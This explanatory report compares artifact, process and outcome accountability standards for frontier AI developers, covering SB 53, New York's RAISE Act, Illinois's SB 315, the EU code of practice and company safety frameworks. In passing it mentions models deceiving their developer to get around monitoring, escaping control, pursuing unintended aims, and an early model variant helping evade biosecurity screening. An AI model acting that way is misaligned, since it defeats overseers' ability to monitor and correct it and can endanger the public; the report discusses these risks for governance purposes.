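# Artifact-based and process-based accountability standards for frontier AI developers

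## What it means to judge a developer by its documents or by its process

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write software and help with scientific research, but the same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. A model might also act against its developer's wishes. Outsiders, such as regulators and auditors, use accountability standards to judge how a company handles these risks. A standard can apply to the documents a company produces, the quality of its reasoning, or the level of risk its models pose. A company can do well by one standard and badly by another, so the choice of standard can change how it is judged.

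### What a developer decides, and when

The decisions begin long before the public sees a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company must decide whether to start or continue a training run and how strictly to isolate the computers that run the model. During internal deployment, the company's own staff use the model, so the company must decide what the model can access and who monitors it. Customers get access only during external deployment, when they may misuse the model.

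OpenAI's Astra model shows that a risk finding can matter before release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's rules require safeguards during a Critical model's development, regardless of its release plans, according to the evaluation group METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification in September. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them during expert-led tests.

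Developers rarely face a simple choice between releasing a model and withholding it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two forms of one model that the company released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, and only vetted users get direct access to it.

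Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the final decision on a risk assessment and on the plans that depend on it. The board and a separate oversight trust hear of the decision afterwards, but they must approve it if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company judges the residual risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If it accepts that risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

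### The documents that come out

A safety framework is the standing policy behind such decisions, in which a developer publishes how it will assess and reduce severe risks. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research centre, Anthropic published the first framework, eleven other companies have followed, and laws in several places now build on these frameworks. The frameworks vary a good deal. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and eight set conditions for halting development.

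The system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a particular model on its tests, risks and safeguards. It developed from a simpler format. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed records of one or two pages with nine headings, from intended use and training data to ethical considerations and caveats. These were meant to help readers judge whether a model was fair and fit for use. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no way of learning this beforehand, so the cards were to break down a model's performance by group. The paper's two worked examples covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

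Today's cards cover more than the early ones did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on internal deployment, on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and on threat modelling, or working out how a model could lead to harm. Cards can also include unflattering results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without the usual production safeguards, the model refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Still, Mitchell and colleagues designed the format to describe a product, and a description does not by itself explain why a company thought release was acceptable. Anthropic now publishes separate Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it commits to saying whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

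Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and the reports on them often come from outside the company. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested OpenAI's models on a realistic company network with no deliberately planted way in. It first turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results therefore do not reflect the models as released to the public.

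A safety case is a different sort of document because its core is an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines it as a report that gives a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The idea comes from older safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). AI companies have not fully adopted it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as an aspiration. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* comes close to a safety case in form, at least on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Its misalignment chapter sets out eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then lists ways the assessment could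 be wrong.

### One duty, written three ways

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sorted rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output. A rule about acting prescribes a technology or a step. A rule about output sets a result that the firm must reach or avoid. A rule about planning requires the firm to work out its own way of controlling a hazard. Their examples of planning rules include American food safety rules from 1996, under which meat and poultry plants must identify the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points where they can control them, set their own limit for each point and keep records.

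For frontier AI, the distinction gives a process standard (planning) and an outcome standard (output). Rules about documents fit less neatly. Coglianese and Lazer treat disclosure as a goal in itself when it is meant to inform the public, and as an elementary kind of planning rule when it is meant to make managers pay attention. A published risk assessment could serve either purpose. It could also inform the public without changing anything inside the company, so it helps to know which purpose its defenders have in mind.

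Developers might have a duty to deal with the danger that a new model will help people attack computer systems. A legislator could write this single duty in any of these ways.

| Standard | The rule | What an inspector looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact standard: a company meets it by producing a specified document, whatever thinking lies behind it | "Publish a cyber-risk assessment before release" | Whether the assessment exists, whether its date precedes the release, whether it has every required part |
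| Process standard: a company meets it by identifying, weighing and deciding about risk well enough, whatever documents result | "Assess cyber risk with the care a competent expert would use" | Which attacks the staff considered, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, what they did with awkward results |
| Outcome standard: a company meets it only if the model or the company stays within a set limit on risk or harm | "Do not release a model above risk level X" | The model and its safeguards, measured against X |

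A developer can pass one rule and fail another. A company might publish a long assessment two days before release, with every section complete, but have tested the model only on exercises that last year's models could already solve. It would pass the artifact rule and fail the process rule. A second company that does excellent work but publishes its assessment a week late would pass the process rule and fail the artifact rule. A third company might be careless throughout and still pass the outcome rule because its model happens to be weak at hacking.

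An inspector can check the artifact rule with a calendar and a checklist, but must know the field to check the process rule. Applying the outcome rule depends on how X is defined, though the rule looks the simplest on paper. One possible limit is OpenAI's top cyber tier, Critical, which covers a model with tools that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This is a limit on capability, which is only part of risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still released them in November 2026, with what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet. If X is a limit on capability, set at the Critical threshold, that release breaks the rule. If X is a limit on residual risk, whether the release breaks the rule depends on how well the safeguards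 hold, which tests with the safeguards switched off cannot show.

### Two things people mean by "process"

Debates about process standards often conflate having procedures with reasoning well about a particular decision. Procedures are internal controls, such as committee meetings, executive sign-off and internal audits, that make a company's rules take effect. Reasoning well means asking the right questions about the specific model and drawing conclusions that the evidence supports.

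Anthropic's policy separates review of the company's process from review of its documents. About once a year, the company commissions an outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments. Under the policy, this review "will focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A separate external review of Risk Reports covers, among other things, "analytical rigor", meaning the strength of the reasoning. Anthropic commits to the second review only in certain cases, chiefly when a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk.

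An inspector can check procedures against documents. An appointment letter shows whether the company has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and a distribution record shows whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted report, as the policy promises. A rule that demands only procedures therefore works much like an artifact standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They similarly measured whether a framework describes the required processes, and they acknowledge that this does not show whether the processes are any good. A company could set a capability threshold so high that no model would trigger it, or promise an outside audit and pick auditors who lack the expertise.

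In the cyber example, the committee may have met on schedule and collected every signature without anyone asking whether the testers had let the model use hacking tools. Procedures are still worth having because they make it more likely that someone without a stake in the launch sees the reasoning while it can still be changed. But the process standard in the table concerns the judgement that procedures are meant to support.

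### Why the line blurs

Outsiders mostly learn about a company's reasoning from what it writes. An inspector who wants to know how OpenAI weighed a residual risk will start with the company's written justification, and so will read a document just as an inspector under an artifact rule would. The reading can also go well beyond a checklist. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6.2 models reported that they performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests. The card was missing nothing, but Mowshowitz, who writes long public commentaries on system cards, disputed what followed from this result. He took it as a sign of lost ground because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

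Inspectors may read documents under both standards. Under an artifact standard, they check whether the documents exist and are complete, while under a process standard they check whether the reasoning in them is sound. A safety case can fall under either. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). This requirement is an artifact standard if filing the document is enough, and a process standard if someone with authority can reject a weak argument and stop the run.

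Some records reveal more about a developer's conduct than others. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers tell governments, one another and independent experts when internal procedures failed or staff did not follow them, which a polished summary would tend to leave out. Dates also help, as in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which gives the sequence of an outside test of biological risks. The testers got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. They reported that an early variant, with one layer of protection switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request on that task, and released the model on 17 November. This is decent evidence that the company acted on a warning, but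 weaker evidence about how it reasons in general, because a developer can fix the one behaviour a tester pointed out and look no further.

A written record may postdate the decision it explains, and the people who made the decision may remember it differently. This is one argument for letting assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, sets out a pilot with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) that includes a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees. Assessors can then compare what employees tell them with the written record, though the company still has a say in which assessors it admits.

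### Gaming, lying and honest error

Gaming a standard means meeting its terms without doing what it is meant to secure. If the company in the example tested its model on stale exercises because they were easy to pass, it was gaming the artifact rule, even though every sentence in its assessment may be true.

Gaming a commitment differs from lying about it or openly breaching it. A company that invents a test score has made a false statement, which a rule against false statements can address. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. This was an open breach, because gaming a commitment requires meeting its terms and xAI did not.

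Honest error is harder to tell from gaming, because the published results can look identical. A careful team may test a model thoroughly in March and find in June that better tools bring out abilities nobody had seen. OpenAI allows for this by treating a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. The careful team and the company with the stale exercises have both published assessments that understate the risk, but only the careful team was trying to measure it. Staff can also game an assessment without meaning to mislead anyone, if they fill in last year's template because it has always been accepted and stop looking for the danger the assessment is meant to find. To tell such cases apart, an outsider would need to know what the staff knew when they chose the tests, which tests they decided against, and what they did once better evidence arrived.

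## What laws and company frameworks require now

As of early December 2026, California is the only American state with a frontier AI law in force. New York's law and parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, a code of practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Six companies have also made voluntary commitments to the White House. Three federal bills would go further, but Congress has passed none of them. Most duties in the state laws concern documents. Legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, but neither state has such a ban today.

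### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

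SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no capability threshold and no minimum amount of outside testing, so a company that sets its thresholds very high still meets this requirement. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so it can loosen a rule before explaining why.

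Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a model. For smaller frontier developers, the report has seven items, none of which concerns danger: the company's web address, a way to contact it, the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to follow its framework. These are all artifact requirements, and a system card that contains this information counts as the report.

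The duty to comply with one's own framework is harder to classify because it depends on what the company wrote. A promise to publish evaluation results becomes an enforceable artifact requirement, a promise that a committee will weigh all the evidence before a release becomes a process requirement, and a promise never to release a model above a stated level of risk becomes an outcome requirement. SB 53 thus binds each company to the standard it chose, however strict or lenient, so a developer that promises little takes on few obligations under this duty.

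The ban on false statements comes closest to a general rule about reasoning. A frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its new model poses little cyber risk, after testing it only on exercises that older models could already solve. If the attorney general sued, the company would have to defend the statement as reasonable, and the court would need to know what the staff tested and what they knew at the time. The case could expose poor reasoning, but only if that reasoning led to a misleading public claim.

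California requires frontier developers to report some information to the state rather than publish it. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include deaths caused by the loss of control of a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

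A large developer that breaches any of these duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a negligible share for the largest developers, so much of the law's deterrent effect must come from publicity and the prospect of penalties for repeated violations.

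### New York and Illinois

In the New York State Senate's text, New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 almost clause by clause, with the same ten topics, transparency report and ban on misleading statements. The differences are small but deliberate. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each risk, while a California framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" it. A regulator could use the words "in detail" to reject a vague framework, though the law still requires only a description. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of obtaining facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

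New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The requirement is structured like a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the statements and can make rules. The RAISE Act lets the office consider further "reporting or publication requirements", so it could demand more documents, but that clause does not mention a limit on risk.

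Unlike the other two states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires independent audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from January 2028. Because the framework and audit duties begin on the same day, the first auditors will have only a short record of compliance with the Illinois framework rule to examine.

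Each year, a large developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance with the section of the law that covers the framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on the company's premises and take no copies or notes.

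The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and must describe and explain any material deviation. This is a compliance review, an outside check of whether a developer followed the law or its own framework. An adequacy review would assess whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough for the risk. For example, a developer's framework might promise a test on "recognised cyber exercises" before each release. If the developer uses recognised exercises that have become far too easy, the auditor could still find that it complied in full.

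The auditor must also give "a detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed and empowered senior people to carry out its obligations. To find out whether a safety officer has any power, an auditor must ask what happened when the officer disagreed with someone. This clause requires an outsider to examine how a company works more closely than any other clause in the three state laws does, but it still concerns procedures rather than the quality of the company's reasoning about a particular model.

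Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York. Under the text that the Illinois General Assembly engrossed before enactment, failing to have the audit done is itself a violation. A poor audit result is not listed as one, although the failures behind it might be.

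### What the drafters took out

The clearest alternative to these laws is an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. It had the same lead author as SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener, and contained all three kinds of standard. The bill's artifact standard required developers to publish a safety protocol. The bill also required them to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. And it prohibited them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable such a harm.

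Reasonable care is a familiar idea in American negligence law, where courts ask whether someone acted as a sensible person would have in the same circumstances. SB 1047 listed four considerations for applying it to AI developers:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- whether it was inferior, comparable or superior to the protocols of developers with similarly powerful models
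- the "quality and rigor" of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk

The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have followed a mediocre protocol perfectly and still lost in court. The comparison with other developers would have let the standard rise as the industry improved, but it could also have excused a practice that every developer shared.

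SB 1047 also had an audit clause, and the clause in Illinois's law closely resembles it, including the words about the "designation and empowerment" of senior personnel. But the two audits would differ in substance. SB 1047 required an audit of compliance with a section that included the duty of reasonable care, so the auditor would have had to assess adequacy by judging whether the developer was careful enough. Illinois's law has no such duty, so its audit is a compliance review.

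SB 1047 would also have made a developer's work easier to check. It would have required the company to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a senior officer to sign an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. SB 53 has neither requirement. SB 1047's maximum penalties were also larger. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. The bill covered a model trained from scratch only if that cost exceeded $100 million, so the maximum penalty for a first violation involving such a model would have been at least about $10 million. A court could also have issued an injunction.

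Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" by covering only large, expensive models. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of those models, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about AI systems and keep pace with the technology, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "severe consequences for bad actors" should be enforceable.

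These reasons are not an argument against judging a developer's care. The complaint about coverage also does not explain what changed, because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, likewise applies only to the largest models and puts most of its duties on companies with high revenue. But SB 53 demands less of those developers than SB 1047 did. For example, SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an early version of SB 53 would only have required them to disclose whether they kept this ability. The final law contains neither requirement. Care itself appears only in the opening findings of SB 53, where legislators observed, without creating any obligation, that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

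New York's drafters also weakened their bill in stages. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) banned a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required an annual independent audit. The version the legislature passed in June dropped the audit but kept the ban, along with a duty to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and keep records that would let others replicate the developer's tests. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

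The ban was an outcome requirement, though a loose one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists it under "strict liability", which means a company can break the rule however careful it has been. But a court could hardly have decided whether a risk was unreasonable without asking what the model was good for and what other safeguards the developer could have used. So the company's reasoning would probably have become evidence about whether it had met the limit.

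Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed to replace the whole bill with language almost identical to SB 53's. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the two sides at first seemed deadlocked. Legislators then won back the 72-hour deadline and secured the new office and the stronger wording on frameworks. They lost the ban, as well as a definition of covered companies based on computing costs that would have covered well-funded developers with little revenue. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that rewrote it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut both maximum penalties by 90%. The amendment also removed the attorney general's power to seek an injunction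 under the act.

At least one change in the rewrite went against developers. The June text had a narrow test for when a developer was responsible for harm that someone else inflicted with its model. The final version replaces this test with California's broader one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But the broader test matters less because the law no longer includes the ban on risky releases that it would have supported.

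Hochul wanted to match California's law for its own sake, but doing so also lets developers that operate in all three states write one framework and one kind of report. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws effectively amount to a national standard. City & State New York reports that California's legislators changed SB 53 significantly at the urging of powerful AI companies. Assembly Member Alex Bores, one of the New York sponsors, called SB 53 "merely a first step", and Illinois restored one of the lost provisions, the audit.

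### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. The act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

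The chapter requires two main documents: a framework, as in the American states, and a Model Report, which the company sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company must update both as circumstances change, report serious incidents, and keep records that the AI Office can request. Signatories need to publish only summaries of the two documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

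The Code differs most from the state laws in what it requires before anyone writes the Model Report. The company must follow a structured process to identify risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must gather evidence, model how harm could occur and estimate how likely and severe that harm would be. Its tests must be rigorous, and its testers must be qualified and have enough time and computing power. They must also draw out the model's abilities as well as a capable attacker could. A company that tested a model only on outdated cyber exercises could satisfy SB 53 if its framework allowed this, but it would not meet the Code's assessment requirements even if it filed every document on time.

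The Model Report must then give a detailed justification of why the remaining risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same elements when it describes how the company accepts residual risk. The document and the reasoning are hard to separate here, because the Code gives the AI Office grounds to object if the argument in the report it receives is weak.

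The chapter also contains something like an outcome requirement. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. It must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to outside assessment.

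### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary agreements to legislation. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported the first firm deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

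The dates are in an awkward order, because companies must choose their auditors a month before the deadline for setting standards for the controls that the auditors will presumably examine. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment rather than a fine. The January standards will determine how demanding the commitments are. If they only require a company to have a safety team, an audit will only check paperwork. Auditors could check something more useful if the standards required the safety team to see test results in time to delay a release.

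The accord could also affect compliance in Illinois, where SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal text must cover incident reporting and require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, so standards for internal controls alone would not qualify.

The table groups the main provisions by what a company must do to comply. It includes the two texts that never became lasting law, because they show what current laws lack.

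| Text | Artifact requirements | Process requirements | Outcome requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Any process the company's own framework promises | Any limit the company's own framework sets |
| RAISE Act as amended, New York (from January 2027) | As in California, with more detail in the framework, plus a disclosure statement | As in California | As in California |
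| SB 315, Illinois (from 2027, framework and audit from 2028) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a published audit report | As in California, plus internal controls that an auditor assesses every year | As in California |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Framework, Model Report, incident reports | Structured risk assessment, rigorous tests, a justified decision | Proceed only if risk is acceptable, by criteria the company sets and justifies |
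| White House accord (voluntary) | None with a reported date | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal controls | None reported |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed in 2024) | Safety protocol, test records, audit report, signed annual statement | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since replaced) | Safety protocol, test records, incident reports | Appropriate safeguards, yearly review of the protocol | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

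The three state laws ban misleading statements. This ban governs what a company publishes, but a company's defence may depend on how it reasoned, so the ban does not fit neatly into any column.

### What the companies have promised

The state laws make a developer's own framework enforceable, so what a developer must do depends partly on how its framework is worded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made quite different promises about who decides and who checks.

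Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of planned safety work, in addition to the system cards that accompany its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions under the policy. The board and the oversight trust must approve in only one case, and in all others they could object only through their general powers over the company. The yearly outside review of procedures resembles the audit that Illinois will require. The external review of a Risk Report's reasoning goes beyond anything in the state laws, but the policy does not require it for every report, so a weak report could go unreviewed.

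Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff prepare one report on a model's dangerous capabilities and another on the safeguards against them. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership may accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees this work and can review the decisions, and the board can reverse them. This gives the board a broader formal power to intervene than Anthropic's policy does, though directors are unlikely to use it if they are not told of a disagreement. The public normally sees the system card but not the internal reports. The framework provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing and an evaluation is available and feasible, so the company decides when to seek one. Its pilot of embedded assessors gives outsiders closer access, but OpenAI could end a pilot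 more easily than a commitment in the framework.

Google DeepMind relies more on safety cases. Version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, defines "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model could pose severe risks without safeguards. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model externally. It does the same before large-scale internal use of models that reach certain levels in AI research, because such models could speed up the development of more dangerous ones. Release can go ahead only once the "appropriate governance function" judges the safety case adequate. The phrase does not identify a person or committee, so an outsider cannot tell from it who would be accountable for a bad decision. An earlier version gave examples of responsible bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The company aims to inform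 governments if a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but the framework does not commit it to a regular outside audit.

None of the three frameworks gives an outside body a veto over release, and the insiders who decide also have a stake in the company's commercial success. Employees who disagree have some legal protection. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report certain concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and share the reports each quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. Illinois's law has similar provisions. New York's final version has none, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety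 Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

California's whistleblower protection covers only concerns about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. An evaluator who believes that a committee disregarded an inconvenient test result would need reasonable cause to think that one of these applied. If the company's framework requires the committee to consider all relevant results, disregarding one may breach the framework and therefore violate the law. If the framework requires only that the committee meet, the evaluator would have to show reasonable grounds for believing that the model was dangerous, even though the committee may have failed to find out whether it was.

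## The case for judging documents

State legislators settled on document rules after stricter bills failed, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) calls California's choice "political rather than technical". But some defend document rules on principle, starting from what a regulator can check.

### What a small office can enforce

Under an artifact standard, an official who has to check ten developers' releases in a year can apply one checklist to all of them. A second official would nearly always reach the same answer, so a company cannot easily complain of unequal treatment or argue that a missing report should be excused. Under a process standard, the official would have to understand every model's tests, and many of the people who understand them work for the developers. An agency can notice that a report is missing even if it lacks technical competence and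 the legal authority to act. Kolt and colleagues list both among the things an agency needs to make full use of safety reports, and warn that building these up will take "significant time and talent".

Judging documents also helps companies. Under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, a developer might have learned whether its work was good enough only when a court ruled on it. A list of required contents tells staff before release what they must prepare. Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* around the time he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that the burden should be modest because companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

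They add that forcing a company to publish something can raise First Amendment problems, so American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive. Test results fit that description better than an opinion on whether a model is safe enough.

In many cases, Bommasani and colleagues prefer public disclosure to disclosure only to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to spot a technology's harms. A published commitment gives these people a fixed text to compare with what the company does. Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken its promise over Grok 4's model card because the promise was public and the card was plainly missing.

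Employees can also use the text. Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that a company may break its own safety policy without breaking any law, which leaves a worried employee with nothing illegal to report. SB 53 narrowed that gap by making a large developer's framework binding. But according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, legislators cut the protections for outside evaluators at the last minute, and a non-disclosure agreement can stop an evaluator from taking a concern to the company's board or a regulator. Some of the people best able to check a report against the facts may therefore have to keep quiet.

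### Disclosure first, rules later

California's building code limits the height of a household step to 7.5 inches. Bommasani and colleagues cite the code as an example of strict regulation that works, and they credit its success to a long period of trial and error. An inspector can enforce the rule with a tape measure because others have already worked out what makes a staircase safe. Nobody has worked out the equivalent for AI, such as how many hours of expert effort should go into testing a model's hacking skills before a company trusts the result.

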